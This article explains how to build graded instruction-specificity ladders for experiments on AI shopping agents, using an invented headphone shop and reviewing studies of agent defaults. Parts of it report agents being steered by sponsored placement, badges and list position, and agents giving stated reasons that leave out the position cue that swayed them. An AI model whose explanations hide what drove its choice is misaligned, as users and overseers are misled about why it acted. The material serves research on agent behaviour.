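# Building Graded Instruction-Specificity Ladders for AI Agent Choice Experiments

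## What is an instruction-specificity ladder?

An instruction-specificity ladder is a set of requests for the same task, ordered from one that specifies every property of the desired item to one that only names the item. Researchers give each request to an AI agent, keep the available options the same, and record what it picks. Vaguer requests leave more of the decision to the agent, so researchers can see how it uses that freedom.

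The question arose in research on agents that use websites. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* that these agents are not neutral optimisers, and listed levels of instruction specificity as future work.

No published experiment appears to have run a complete ladder in a shop, removing one attribute at a time. Anyone building one has to borrow from studies that each covered part of a ladder.

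### Agents and delegated choices

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites for a person. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model reads the instruction and the page, takes a step such as a search or a click, and uses the result to plan the next one, until it judges the task finished. A shopping agent is a web agent whose task is to find a product and often to buy it.

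Such agents are already on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service that lets agents in ChatGPT complete purchases with the user's approval. It opened to Pro subscribers in the United States. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, American subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan can now let OpenAI's Dots agent buy things too.

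In a delegated choice, a person hands an agent a decision along with some statement of what they want, and the agent decides whatever the statement leaves open. Even when the person approves the purchase, the agent has made much of the decision, because it has already searched the shop, compared a few products and dropped the rest. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in simulated marketplaces, formally describes a user with an objective, a marketplace that offers a set of feasible outcomes, and an agent that returns one of them.

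Statements of this kind are usually incomplete. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of how agents work with shoppers and travellers, separates the goal ("purchase a pair of running shoes") from the preferences that make one pair better than another, such as a price under $80 or the colour white. A shopper may hold a preference and forget to mention it. Some preferences are weak enough that the shopper would give them up for a good pair. Others do not exist yet. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates cannot ask for them, but may want them once the agent mentions a shoe that has one. *Beyond expert users* (2026) builds on this last case and argues that agents should help people construct their preferences as well as draw them out.

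In 2026, Visa tested 22 AI models on this problem in 15 shopping scenarios. In one, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but leaves out the budget, the video format and the need for the set to work for gaming. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that many agents misunderstood what the customer wanted or did not know what to ask. The five models that uncovered the most unstated requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest.

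Evidence from real users is thinner. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes a long answer with citations. They selected the conversations in which someone rephrased a question after reading the answer. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final questions, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. This figure doesn't estimate how many requests are incomplete, because it leaves out questions that were never rephrased, and the users were researchers rather than shoppers. It does suggest that people who rephrase a question usually add information rather than just change the wording.

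An open attribute can therefore mean either that the user does not mind or that the user minds and has not said so. An agent often cannot tell which. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a shopping agent to rate from 0 to 1 how far a request falls short, and to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. A researcher with a ladder is in an easier position, because the researcher wrote the request, knows exactly which attributes it leaves open, and wants to learn what the agent does with those attributes, whether or not a user would have been pleased.

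### A shop with 16 headphones

The following sections use an invented example. A shop sells 16 models of headphones, one for every combination of fit (over-ear or in-ear), colour (black or white), brand (Lorvane or Tesbrik) and tier (lower or upper). Lower-tier headphones cost $40 and have 4.2 stars, while upper-tier headphones cost $90 and have 4.7 stars. The brand names are made up so that an agent can't rely on reviews or advertising from its training.

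An attribute is a property on which the options differ, and a constraint is a statement in the request that limits one attribute, such as "black" or "at least 4.5 stars". The full request constrains every attribute, so that one option fits. The bare goal names only the thing wanted. Every version of the request is a rung, placed by how much it specifies, and the options that satisfy all the constraints on a rung form its admissible set. One way down the ladder looks like this:

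| Request | Attributes left open | Admissible set |
|---|---|---|
| Buy black over-ear Lorvane headphones with at least 4.5 stars | none | 1 |
| Buy over-ear Lorvane headphones with at least 4.5 stars | colour | 2 |
| Buy over-ear headphones with at least 4.5 stars | colour, brand | 4 |
| Buy over-ear headphones | colour, brand, tier | 8 |
| Buy headphones | colour, brand, tier, fit | 16 |

Each attribute divides the shop into equal halves, so deleting a constraint doubles the admissible set, regardless of the order in which constraints are deleted. In a real shop, deleting "black" might add three products, while deleting the brand might add three hundred. A researcher would then struggle to tell whether the agent's choice changed because of the attribute or because of the number of new options.

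Existing benchmarks already provide the two ends of such a ladder. WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products, gives the agent a full description of the item at the start. *ChatShop* (2024) took 1,500 of those instructions and cut each one down to the type of item, so the agent had to ask the shopper for the rest. A ladder adds the rungs in between, which let a researcher connect a change in the agent's choice to a particular missing piece of information.

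Price and rating rise together in the invented shop so that the agent has to trade one against the other. Suppose every pair had 4.7 stars and the tiers differed only in price. An agent that bought the $40 pair would show only that it avoids a worse deal. Economists and health researchers call the cheaper pair dominant because it is at least as good on every attribute and better on one. *Patient preferences for key organizational features of primary cardiovascular care in Quebec*, a survey in which patients chose between imaginary medical practices, excluded dominant options from its choice sets because they give no information about how people trade one attribute against another.

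With these tiers, an agent has to choose between saving $50 and getting another 0.5 stars. Because price and rating rise together across all 16 products, the experiment can't show whether an agent that buys the $90 pair wants the higher rating or treats the high price as a sign of quality. Asking for "at least 4.5 stars" also determines the price, since only the $90 headphones qualify. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) aimed to measure how far nudges on a product page sway an agent, so it reran its experiments with pairs of products that had equal ratings, and then with equal prices as well, to take both out of the comparison. Colour, fit and brand don't need this care here, since black, for example, is no better a deal than white.

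### What fills the gap

A default is the value an agent tends to choose, for whatever reason, when the request doesn't specify an attribute. For example, if an agent buys white headphones in most runs where the request doesn't specify a colour, white is its default in that shop.

One possible cause is a model prior, a tendency the model brings from training regardless of the page it sees. Wen and colleagues found signs of this in research agents. They traced each word of the agents' searches to the user's question, earlier searches or documents already retrieved, and attributed the rest to the model's own knowledge. They report that when they removed information from the question, the searches drew less on the question and more on words they attributed to the model's own knowledge. Some of this shift probably occurred because a shorter question has fewer words to borrow, but it fits their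 broader finding that the agents filled gaps from training instead of asking the user.

The other possible cause is an environmental cue, a feature of the page that can sway the choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tests a range of these cues by showing an agent eight products in random order, attaching "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock tags at random, and randomly varying prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. In the headphone shop, an agent that buys white pairs wherever they appear on the page probably has a prior. If it buys a white pair only because that pair is listed first, it is responding to a cue. A ladder alone reveals the default, but finding its source also requires changing the page.

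### From a missing constraint to a cause

Suppose that an agent receives the full request 100 times and buys the black pair every time. It then receives the request without "black" 100 times and buys the white pair in 70 of them. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The agent had the same 16 headphones in front of it under both requests.
2. The second request contained one constraint fewer and otherwise matched the first.
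3. The agent's choices differed.
4. So the missing constraint made the difference.

In this case the agent tended to buy white unless the instruction said "black". If it had kept buying black after the word was deleted, that would probably mean its default matched the constraint, not that it ignores colour. It therefore helps to look at what the agent buys on each rung, as well as whether the purchase changed from the rung above.

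Li and colleagues keep the request and the products fixed and switch on eight common marketplace practices, including sponsored placement, hidden extra costs and scarcity notices. Across five model families, the share of runs in which the agent bought the product that best met the request fell from 78.6% to 17.3%. Because only the presentation differed, they can attribute the fall to it. A ladder uses the same logic but keeps the page fixed and changes the request.

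The agents in that experiment found the right product only 78.6% of the time, even though each request singled out one product and the page was neutral. They chose from roughly 70 products, so a shop with 16 headphones is easier, but the full request is a useful check in either case. If an agent cannot find the black over-ear Lorvane pair when the request spells it out, its purchases further down the ladder may reflect mistakes as much as any preference.

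The step from different choices to a cause needs a fixed environment, matched wording and enough runs.

The choice environment is everything the agent meets apart from the request: the options and their order, the page, the tools, and the developer's standing instructions. Small changes to it can affect choices far more than a missing word does. In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one product, which was not the best match, from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents bought it in none of 60 runs before the move and in 48 of 60 after. If a shop reordered its listings between one rung and the next, a researcher could easily mistake the resulting change for the effect of the deleted constraint. The environment also includes the agent's memory. According to iAfrica, Dots draws on a user's past conversations to remember preferences, so an agent like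 it might supply "black" from an earlier chat after the researcher had removed it from the request.

Matched requests share their task, phrasing and format and differ only in the constraints they contain. Even small differences in wording can affect an agent's choice. Li and colleagues gave an agent two preferences, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life, without specifying which mattered more, and changed only the order in which the request listed them. When one preference came first, the agent bought the product that was best on it, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 runs. When the other came first, the agent followed that one in 41 of 50. A researcher who deletes a constraint and also rewords the rest of the sentence might therefore change the agent's choice through the rewording.

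The same agent given the same request does not always do the same thing. In Visa's test, every model had three attempts at each scenario. The models passed 57.2% of all runs but passed all three attempts in only 34.2% of cases, so about two in five passes came from a model that failed the same scenario on another attempt. Some of this inconsistency may come from the conversation with the simulated customer, which a ladder does not need, but an agent alone in a shop can vary too. If an agent buys a white pair in a single run after "black" is deleted from the request, it may have a firm leaning towards white, but an agent that picks colours at random would also buy white half the time. The random agent would buy white in all of ten independent runs only about once in a thousand tries.

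## What do agents choose when they are given only a goal?

Agents that receive only a goal tend to quickly choose something cheap, highly rated or heavily reviewed. One model will often buy the same product nearly every time, while another model given the same list buys a different one. The experiments vary widely in size, and most of the evidence fits more than one explanation.

### Cheap headphones and short searches

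Gebreegziabher and colleagues built copies of six websites for shopping, flights, restaurants, car rental, accommodation and property. The shopping site imitates Amazon, and the restaurant site imitates Yelp. Using copies kept advertisements and listings from changing between runs. The researchers wrote 14 tasks for these sites, with instructions as short as "Buy milk" and "Rent a car for a weekend trip".

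Four agents attempted the tasks. Three were models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, that controlled a browser through the open-source library Browser-use, and the fourth was OpenAI's web agent, Operator. The experiment had three conditions. In the values condition, the prompt gave the user one of six broad values, such as frugality, tradition or universalism (concern for other people and for nature). In the preferences condition, it gave the user one of six narrower wishes, such as vegan products, luxury or cost savings. The baseline prompt contained only the task.

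The researchers dropped every run in which the agent failed to reach the final page, which left 427 valid runs, about 76% of the total. Of these, 220 had a value, 152 had a preference and 55 had no guidance. For the three shopping tasks, the researchers then calculated the price percentile of each unguided purchase among the products on offer. A purchase at the 10th percentile is cheaper than about 90% of the products.

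| Task | Mean price percentile of unguided purchases | Chance that four random purchases average this low |
|---|---|---|
| Buy milk | 27.7 | 6% |
| Buy headphones | 9.4 | 0.1% |
| Buy shoes | 41.8 | 29% |

The last column is a rough estimate, not a result from the study. Fourteen tasks and four agents make 56 combinations, so the 55 unguided runs probably include about four purchases of each product. The estimate treats those purchases as independent and every percentile as equally likely. On those assumptions, the headphones are much cheaper than random picks would be, the milk is borderline, and the shoes could easily be random picks. The shoes the agents bought cost $44.26 on average, compared with $50.09 for all the suitable pairs on the site.

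Unguided agents also took fewer steps than guided ones. They usually finished the task by the shortest route, while agents with a value to follow tended to scroll, use filters and compare products before deciding. The researchers suggest that training may reward models for finishing in few steps, which would encourage an agent to stop at the first product it can justify.

The researchers interpret these results as signs of two values, frugality and conformity. The agents often mentioned affordability or a discount when they explained an unguided purchase. When price gave them little basis for choosing, they tended to rely on ratings and best-seller badges, which the researchers count as conformity.

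The small number of purchases is one reason to be cautious about concluding that the agents were frugal. Another is that the mean price percentile equals the median for headphones, and also for shoes. This would happen if the agents bought only one or two different pairs of each. The price of a single listing could then account for most of the result, and the agents may have chosen that listing for a reason other than price. Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that the generic choice was usually the first option on the screen, in an order that came from a language-model recommender. A cheap pair at the top of the page would produce a low percentile even if the agents ignored price.

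Badges are a further complication. The researchers used discount, best-seller and popularity badges in six of the 14 tasks. When told that the user valued frugality, the agents consistently bought the first headphones with a discount badge, even though comparable pairs without a badge cost less. The unguided agents shopped on the same page, so their choice of headphones, which is the study's best evidence for frugality, could reflect an attraction to discount badges rather than to low prices.

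The evidence for conformity is weaker because it comes mainly from what the agents wrote about their choices. A high rating is also evidence of quality, so an agent can buy a well-rated shoe without caring what other people buy. On eight of the tasks, the researchers also added no best-seller badge for an agent to follow.

The missing quarter of the runs matters most for the step counts. An agent that searched at length for a vegan option and never reached the final page would drop out of the results, along with all its steps. If each agent tried each task once without guidance, only one of those 56 runs failed, and nearly all the dropped runs had instructions that stated a value or a preference. The guided averages would then come from the runs that went smoothly, while the unguided average would include almost every run.

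### Price and position in a shuffled shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* provides better evidence on price. Its simulated shop, ACES, shuffles eight products and varies their prices at random, so a cheap product is no more likely than an expensive one to be at the top of the page. The agents were given generic requests, such as for a good stapler or a good washing machine.

All three models in the main experiment (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) favoured lower prices and higher ratings. Cutting a product's price by 10% raised its odds of purchase by about 19% to 26%, depending on the model. Adding 0.1 stars to its rating raised a 10% chance of purchase to between 15% and 20%. Gebreegziabher and colleagues noticed the same pattern, and here position cannot explain it.

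The preference for low prices was not very strong, though. If a product moved from the bottom row to the top, its price could rise by 113% without making Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to choose it. The figure was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### One model, one favourite

The ACES study also included a version that changed only the products' positions on the page and kept their prices, ratings and descriptions fixed. Each model made 1,000 purchases in each product category. An agent that chose at random would have bought each of the eight products about 12.5% of the time. The models often bought mainly a few favourites, and some products never sold. Position cannot explain these preferences, because every product appeared all over the page.

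The favourites could change abruptly when a model was updated. During the project, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished model, and the researchers repeated the test with the same products. The best-selling office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. A Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points. The preview model had slightly avoided products in the top row. The finished model's odds of buying a product were about 1.8 times as high in the top row as in the bottom row.

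A model's choices can also drift while its name stays the same. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, being in the top row multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 1.4 in August 2025 and 1.9 in September. The effect hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 over the same weeks. A researcher who tested a full request in August and a bare goal in September could mistake this drift for an effect of the request.

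All of these models are now old. In November 2026, a writer for Search Engine Journal, a search marketing trade publication, described a test of newer ones using Shopify's product catalogue. The writer ran six searches, such as "coffee beans" and "yoga mat", and saved the first 20 results of each. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 then received the same lists and a short instruction to choose one product for the shopper and give a reason. The shopper's request contained only the search words. Each model made 50 choices per search, with no memory of its other choices.

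The three models did not all share a favourite in any search, but each model's own choices were very consistent. On average, Sonnet 5 picked its favourite 94% of the time, Opus 5 89% and Haiku 4.5 67%. In the search for a water bottle, Opus chose an Owala bottle all 50 times. Haiku chose a nobl bottle 45 times, and Sonnet chose the same one 39 times.

The models saw identical lists in an identical order, so differences this large must come from the models. But Haiku may have picked the nobl bottle for its review count rather than its brand. In the searches for backpacks, coffee beans and water bottles, Haiku and Sonnet most often picked the product with the most reviews, and they often cited the count as a reason. Shopify's catalogue listed 447,221 reviews for the nobl bottle, about 68 times the 6,537 on nobl's own product page. With the smaller figure, it would have had far fewer reviews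 than the Owala bottle, which had 34,394, and Haiku and Sonnet might have chosen differently.

This experiment covers only six searches, run by one writer with one company's models. But the article includes the exact instruction and many of the counts, so others can easily repeat it.

### Cues that the agents don't mention

The same writer tested position by reversing the results of eight skincare searches, so that the catalogue's top product came last. Each model made ten choices per search in each order. Haiku picked that product 28 times out of 80 when it came first and 11 times when it came last. Sonnet picked it 15 times and 11 times. In one search for mineral sunscreen, all three models almost stopped picking the top product when it came last. None of the models' stated reasons mentioned position.

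An agent's stated reasons can therefore leave out something that affected its choice. This weakens any explanation of default choices that relies on those reasons, including the one that attributes unguided purchases to frugality and conformity.

Position may also affect which products an agent inspects before it compares them. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, but they were still less likely to inspect listings further down the page, and least likely to inspect those in the middle. If an agent doesn't choose a pair of white headphones listed mid-page, it may never have inspected them.

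Labels can also have a large effect. In ACES, if a product had a 10% chance of purchase, an "Overall Pick" label raised that chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. ACES assigned the labels at random, so better products weren't more likely to receive them.

These figures come from a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It scores each product on its price, rating, position and labels, and products with higher scores are bought more often. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of purchase by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being bought has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The label raises those odds to about 0.32, which is a 24% chance.

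Researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that persuasive messages, such as claims of scarcity or popularity, consistently shifted agents' choices, even between otherwise identical products. People were far less sensitive to these messages.

### When the request says a little more

An agent's choice without guidance is easier to interpret when compared with its choice under a stated requirement. In the ACES tests, agents received a budget, a colour or a brand that only one of the eight products matched. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed these tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of runs. These models could clearly read the page and follow a constraint, so their habits under a generic request are unlikely to come from simply misreading the listings.

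In another test, the researchers kept the generic request but added that the user was price sensitive and that the agent should ignore position. A 10% price cut then raised a product's odds of purchase by 81% to 165%, compared with 18% to 23% when they reran the generic request that same month. The instruction to ignore position had little effect on the agent's price sensitivity on its own, so the statement that the user was price sensitive almost certainly caused the jump. This agrees with the MIT Media Lab's finding that agents treat a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule.

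The statement about price also changed how agents responded to other attributes. Ratings had less effect on all three models' choices, and the advantage of an "Overall Pick" label nearly disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. In a ladder, an agent's default on one attribute can therefore depend on what the request says about another. For example, an agent in the headphone shop might buy white because a white pair has a badge. Adding "I'm on a budget" might make the badge less important, and the agent could switch to black even though the request still doesn't mention colour.

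Telling an agent to ignore position was much less effective than telling it about the user. Products in the top row still had an advantage with all three models when the instruction to ignore position was the only addition to the prompt.

The Shopify test also included a more detailed request. The writer asked each model 100 times for "mineral sunscreen SPF 50" and 100 times for the same sunscreen "under $25, for oily skin". This design could show whether the extra detail changes the purchase, but not whether the budget or the skin type was responsible, because the second request added both at once.

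### Three readings of a default

An agent may buy the same product repeatedly because of a model prior, a preference from its training. ACES suggests this, since agents kept choosing the same favourites when the page was shuffled. The change in best-sellers when Google updated Gemini also suggests it, because nothing else had changed.

Another possibility is that the agent is guessing what a typical buyer wants. Opus 5 wrote as if it were doing this. It described its choice as "safe" or "safest" in 222 of 300 picks, while Sonnet did so 11 times and Haiku once. Given "coffee beans", it picked a medium roast 48 times out of 50 and described the roast as a crowd-pleaser. In a sunscreen search, it sometimes wrote that it had ruled out tinted, powder or stick products, which the shopper had never mentioned. An agent that guesses this way might drop its usual choice as soon as it learned something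 about the buyer. It might also be serving the user quite well, because a medium roast is a sensible choice for a buyer it knows nothing about.

Experimenters can prompt this kind of guess without meaning to study it. The generic ACES request said that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked the agent to judge "what would work well for a typical person", so an agent that followed it had to imagine an average shopper. The Shopify instruction had no such sentence, so Opus seems to have imagined one on its own. Researchers should leave such a sentence out of a bare goal unless they want to study the guess.

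The agent may also be reacting to cues on the page, in which case a different layout would produce a different default. The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from the reversed skincare lists and the random labels in ACES.

These explanations overlap in practice. Haiku's choice of the nobl bottle depended on a large number in the catalogue, but also on Haiku's tendency to rely on such numbers, which Opus did not share. Opus may have learned in training that most people like medium roast, in which case its guess about buyers is also a kind of prior. The explanations still differ in what would change the purchase: a different model, more information about the buyer, or a different page.

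### What two requests cannot show

Suppose an agent in the headphone shop receives the full request 100 times and buys the black over-ear Lorvane pair for $90 every time. It then receives "Buy headphones" 100 times and buys the white in-ear Tesbrik pair for $40, which is first on the page, 80 times.

The difference between 0 and 80 purchases is far too large to be chance. But the agent might favor cheap products, assume that most people would rather spend $40, or take the first listing. Any of these would produce the 80 purchases without affecting the full request, which only one product satisfies. Running each request another thousand times would give a more precise figure than 80%, but it wouldn't rule out any of the three explanations.

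The comparison also cannot show which missing attribute mattered, because all four constraints disappeared at once and the new pair differs from the old one in colour, fit, brand and tier. An agent buys a whole product and cannot pick each attribute separately, so its choice of a white pair does not show that it prefers white when no colour is specified. It may have wanted a $40 pair and taken the first one, which was white.

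Each of the four constraints can be present or absent, which makes 16 possible requests. This experiment used two of them. One agent might buy a $40 pair whenever the request leaves out "at least 4.5 stars", the constraint that fixes the tier. Another might take any detailed request as a sign of a demanding customer and buy a $40 pair only when all the details are gone. Both would buy the $90 pair under the full request and a $40 pair under the bare goal. But if the request were "Buy black over-ear Lorvane headphones", the first agent would spend $40 and the second would spend $90.

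## How are the requests written, from every attribute fixed to a bare goal?

Researchers can produce matched requests by writing the full request by hand and deleting constraints from it by a fixed rule. In the headphone shop, this produces all 16 possible requests. The steps are:

1. List the attributes on which the options differ.
2. Write the full request by hand, with one constraint for each attribute.
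3. Give each constraint its own slot in the sentence.
4. Produce the other requests by emptying slots.
5. Count the admissible set for each request.
6. Ask people to check that every request reads naturally and contains no hint of a deleted constraint.

### Writing and checking the sentences

Only properties that vary belong on the list. If every pair in the shop were wireless, asking for wireless headphones would exclude nothing. Price and rating vary, but they rise together in this shop, so they go on the list as one attribute, tier.

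Counting the admissible set reveals any attribute the researcher forgot. If the shop sold every pair both with and without a microphone, the supposedly full request would admit two products, and the agent would still have a choice on the top rung.

The headphone requests all use the template "Buy [colour] [fit] [brand] headphones [rating]". A researcher can empty any slot without changing the other words or making the sentence ungrammatical. A livelier request, such as "Get me Lorvane's flagship over-ears in black", would be much harder to shorten. "Flagship" hints at the upper tier, and "over-ears" names both the product and its fit, so a researcher who deletes the fit has to find a new noun.

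The slots should also stay in the same order, because Li and colleagues found that agents tended to favour the preference listed first in a request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to test coding agents, with one explicit instruction per task written by hand and the other 31 derived by slot substitution.

When details are removed from a request, leftover hints are harder to catch than clumsy grammar. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, each with a full request and six versions in which something was ambiguous or missing. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped draft the six versions, and the researchers reviewed them. The model's instructions were to remove leftover clues and to check whether the names, descriptions, outputs or error messages of the agent's tools revealed the missing information. The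 researchers kept their notes on each change where the agent couldn't read them.

Some of their published examples still have problems. In a sales-report task, they removed the guidance about which data source to trust, but the agent still had a tool called "task_read_primary_data", whose name suggests the answer. In a scheduling task, they deleted a ban on opening protected files and added a sentence that invited the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful. An agent that opened the files might have done so because the ban was gone or because of the invitation.

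The headphone requests may contain a hint too. Many people would call the in-ear pairs earbuds, so "Buy headphones" might suggest an over-ear pair even though it doesn't mention fit. One way to check is to show people the 16 products and a request, and ask them to mark every product that would satisfy it. If they mark only over-ear pairs for "Buy headphones", the word "headphones" is restricting the fit. Asking people to guess the missing attribute would be less informative, since they might guess black only because black headphones are common.

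### Measuring specificity in bits

If a shop has N products and a request admits k of them, the specificity of the request is log₂(N/k) bits. One bit corresponds to halving the number of products. The full headphone request takes the shop from 16 products to one, which is four halvings, so its specificity is log₂(16/1) = 4 bits. Here is one path down to the bare goal:

| Request | Products admitted | Specificity |
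|---|---|---|
| Buy black over-ear Lorvane headphones with at least 4.5 stars | 1 | 4 bits |
| Buy black over-ear Lorvane headphones | 2 | 3 bits |
| Buy black over-ear headphones | 4 | 2 bits |
| Buy black headphones | 8 | 1 bit |
| Buy headphones | 16 | 0 bits |

This path removes the rating first and the colour last. In this shop, all 24 possible orders go through the same five values because each attribute splits the products in half.

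Counting constraints would give the same numbers here, but not when constraints overlap. "Buy headphones over $50 with at least 4.5 stars" contains two constraints, but both exclude the same eight pairs, so the request has a specificity of only 1 bit. "Buy black over-ear headphones" also contains two constraints but has a specificity of 2 bits. If deleting "over $50" from the first request didn't change the agent's choices, that wouldn't show that the agent ignores price, because the rating constraint would still exclude every pair at $50 or less.

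Counting constraints also misleads when they exclude very different numbers of products. Suppose a shop sells 1,024 pairs of headphones, of which 512 are black and eight are made by Lorvane. On its own, "black" adds 1 bit of specificity and "Lorvane" adds 7. If four of the Lorvane pairs are black, "Buy black Lorvane headphones" has a specificity of 8 bits. Deleting either word removes one constraint, but deleting "black" leaves the agent eight products to choose from, while deleting "Lorvane" leaves it 512. If all eight Lorvane pairs were black, "black" would add no specificity to a request that already named the brand.

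*DeepShop* (2025), a benchmark for shopping agents, counts constraints. It starts with simple queries and makes them harder by adding product attributes, search filters and sorting preferences. The finished queries have on average 0.52 more attributes and 0.37 more sorting preferences than the originals. Counting constraints is a reasonable way to measure how much an agent has to check, but it doesn't measure how many products still match the query. It may be the only practical measure on the live web, where nobody can list every product.

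The measure in bits depends on the shop, so "Buy black headphones" would have a specificity of 0 bits in a shop that sold only black ones. If no product satisfies the request, k is zero and the formula is undefined. The measure also doesn't reflect how much an attribute matters to the buyer. Colour and tier are worth 1 bit each in the headphone shop, although tier changes the bill by $50 and colour doesn't change it.

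The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also defines a fully specified goal as one with exactly one correct solution, but it relies on the model to judge how much is missing from anything vaguer. Bits come from counting products instead, so they don't depend on the agent under test.

### How LHAW removes information

Office and coding tasks vary too much for one template, so *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automates the removal of information. It starts with detailed tasks from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair code; and MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use software tools. The researchers selected tasks that models could complete, or at least get halfway through, with full instructions, so later failures are more likely to come from the missing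 information than from a lack of skill.

A language model divides each task into segments, which are single pieces of information such as a file name or a spending limit. It scores each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality and for guessability. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could work out the right value without being told. For example, the name the user wants for a new file has a guessability of 0 because the agent can't work it out. The name of an existing file has a guessability of 0.5 because the agent might find it by looking in the folder.

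The method ranks segments by criticality × (1 − guessability). If a payroll task depends on an attendance file, the file's name might have a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0.5, which gives a priority of 0.5. A segment that is critical and impossible to guess has a priority of 1.

The model then removes one or more segments in one of three ways. In a spreadsheet task, for example, the user wants the header cells to be sky blue and gives the exact colour code:

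| Version | What the user wants done to the header cells |
|---|---|
| Original | Change the background to sky blue (#87CEEB) |
| Deleted | Change the background |
| Vague words | Change it to "a specific shade of blue" |
| Generic phrase | Change it to "an appropriate color" |

The same example shows why people should check what a model writes. The original also required all cell values to be "horizontally centered in their cells". Deleting the first two words left an instruction to make sure the values are "in their cells", which makes little sense. The model also changed wording unrelated to the missing information, such as turning "Save all changes" into "Save all your changes". These slips probably matter little when testing whether agents can finish a task, but in a choice experiment they would mean that the requests no longer matched.

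Finally, agents attempt each shortened task several times, and the researchers classify the task by the results. A task is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the attempts end in different ways, and benign if every attempt succeeds, presumably because the agents inferred what was missing. These trials are a strength of the method because a model's guess about which details matter may be wrong.

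For the finished benchmark of 285 tasks, the researchers used only deletion and removed one or two segments from each. This table gives the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Full instructions | One segment removed | Two segments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
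| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 38.7% |

Average success fell from 96% to about 51% with one segment missing and 39% with two. A tool for asking a simulated user questions raised success by about 20 percentage points with one segment missing and 34 with two.

Each MCP-Atlas task appears in only one shortened version, so these columns don't form a three-rung ladder over the same tasks. The 100 versions lack 162 segments in total, so 38 tasks must have lost one segment and the other 62 must have lost two. Some of the difference between the last two columns could therefore come from differences between the tasks. The size of the drop also reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, since they deliberately made half of them outcome-critical.

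### Vague words and missing words

Pu and colleagues also compared the three removal methods on tasks from TheAgentCompany, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. It succeeded on 29.6% of the tasks after deletion, 27.5% with generic phrases and 19.2% with vague words. The researchers suggest that vague words often lead agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice. This could explain why vague words did worse than deletion, even though "a specific shade of blue" contains more information than no colour at all.

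Huang and colleagues found the opposite. Their agents did worse when information was missing than when it was ambiguous:

| What the request left unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| The constraints on what the agent may do | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies treated agents' questions. Agents in AM-Bench could ask for missing information, but nobody answered, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask usually failed. The researchers estimated the success rates if each agent that asked had then done as well as it did with the full request. On this estimate, success with a missing goal rises to 36.6%, above the 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. This fits the idea that agents notice a missing detail more easily than an ambiguous one. But success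 is still lower with missing context or constraints than with ambiguous ones, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

For a choice experiment, deleting an attribute from the request is the better method, whichever kind of wording causes more failures. "Buy headphones" and "Buy headphones in a particular colour" both admit all 16 pairs, but the second also implies that the user has a colour in mind, so the agent might search for clues to that colour or ask a question. "Buy headphones in any colour" admits the same 16 pairs but indicates that the user doesn't mind. An experiment could usefully compare "a particular colour" with "any colour", but neither is a substitute for leaving colour out.

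### When a shortened request is a new task

Pu and colleagues discard a shortened task if it has become a different task that an agent can complete as written. In their example, removing the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request to find all users, which is clear but has a different answer. They classified 18 of the 233 candidates shortened by deletion as new tasks.

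A choice experiment needs requests that more than one product can satisfy. "Buy over-ear headphones" is a complete instruction that eight products satisfy, and it doesn't specify a colour, so the agent can't choose the wrong one. The researcher records which pair the agent buys and doesn't mark the purchase as a success or a failure.

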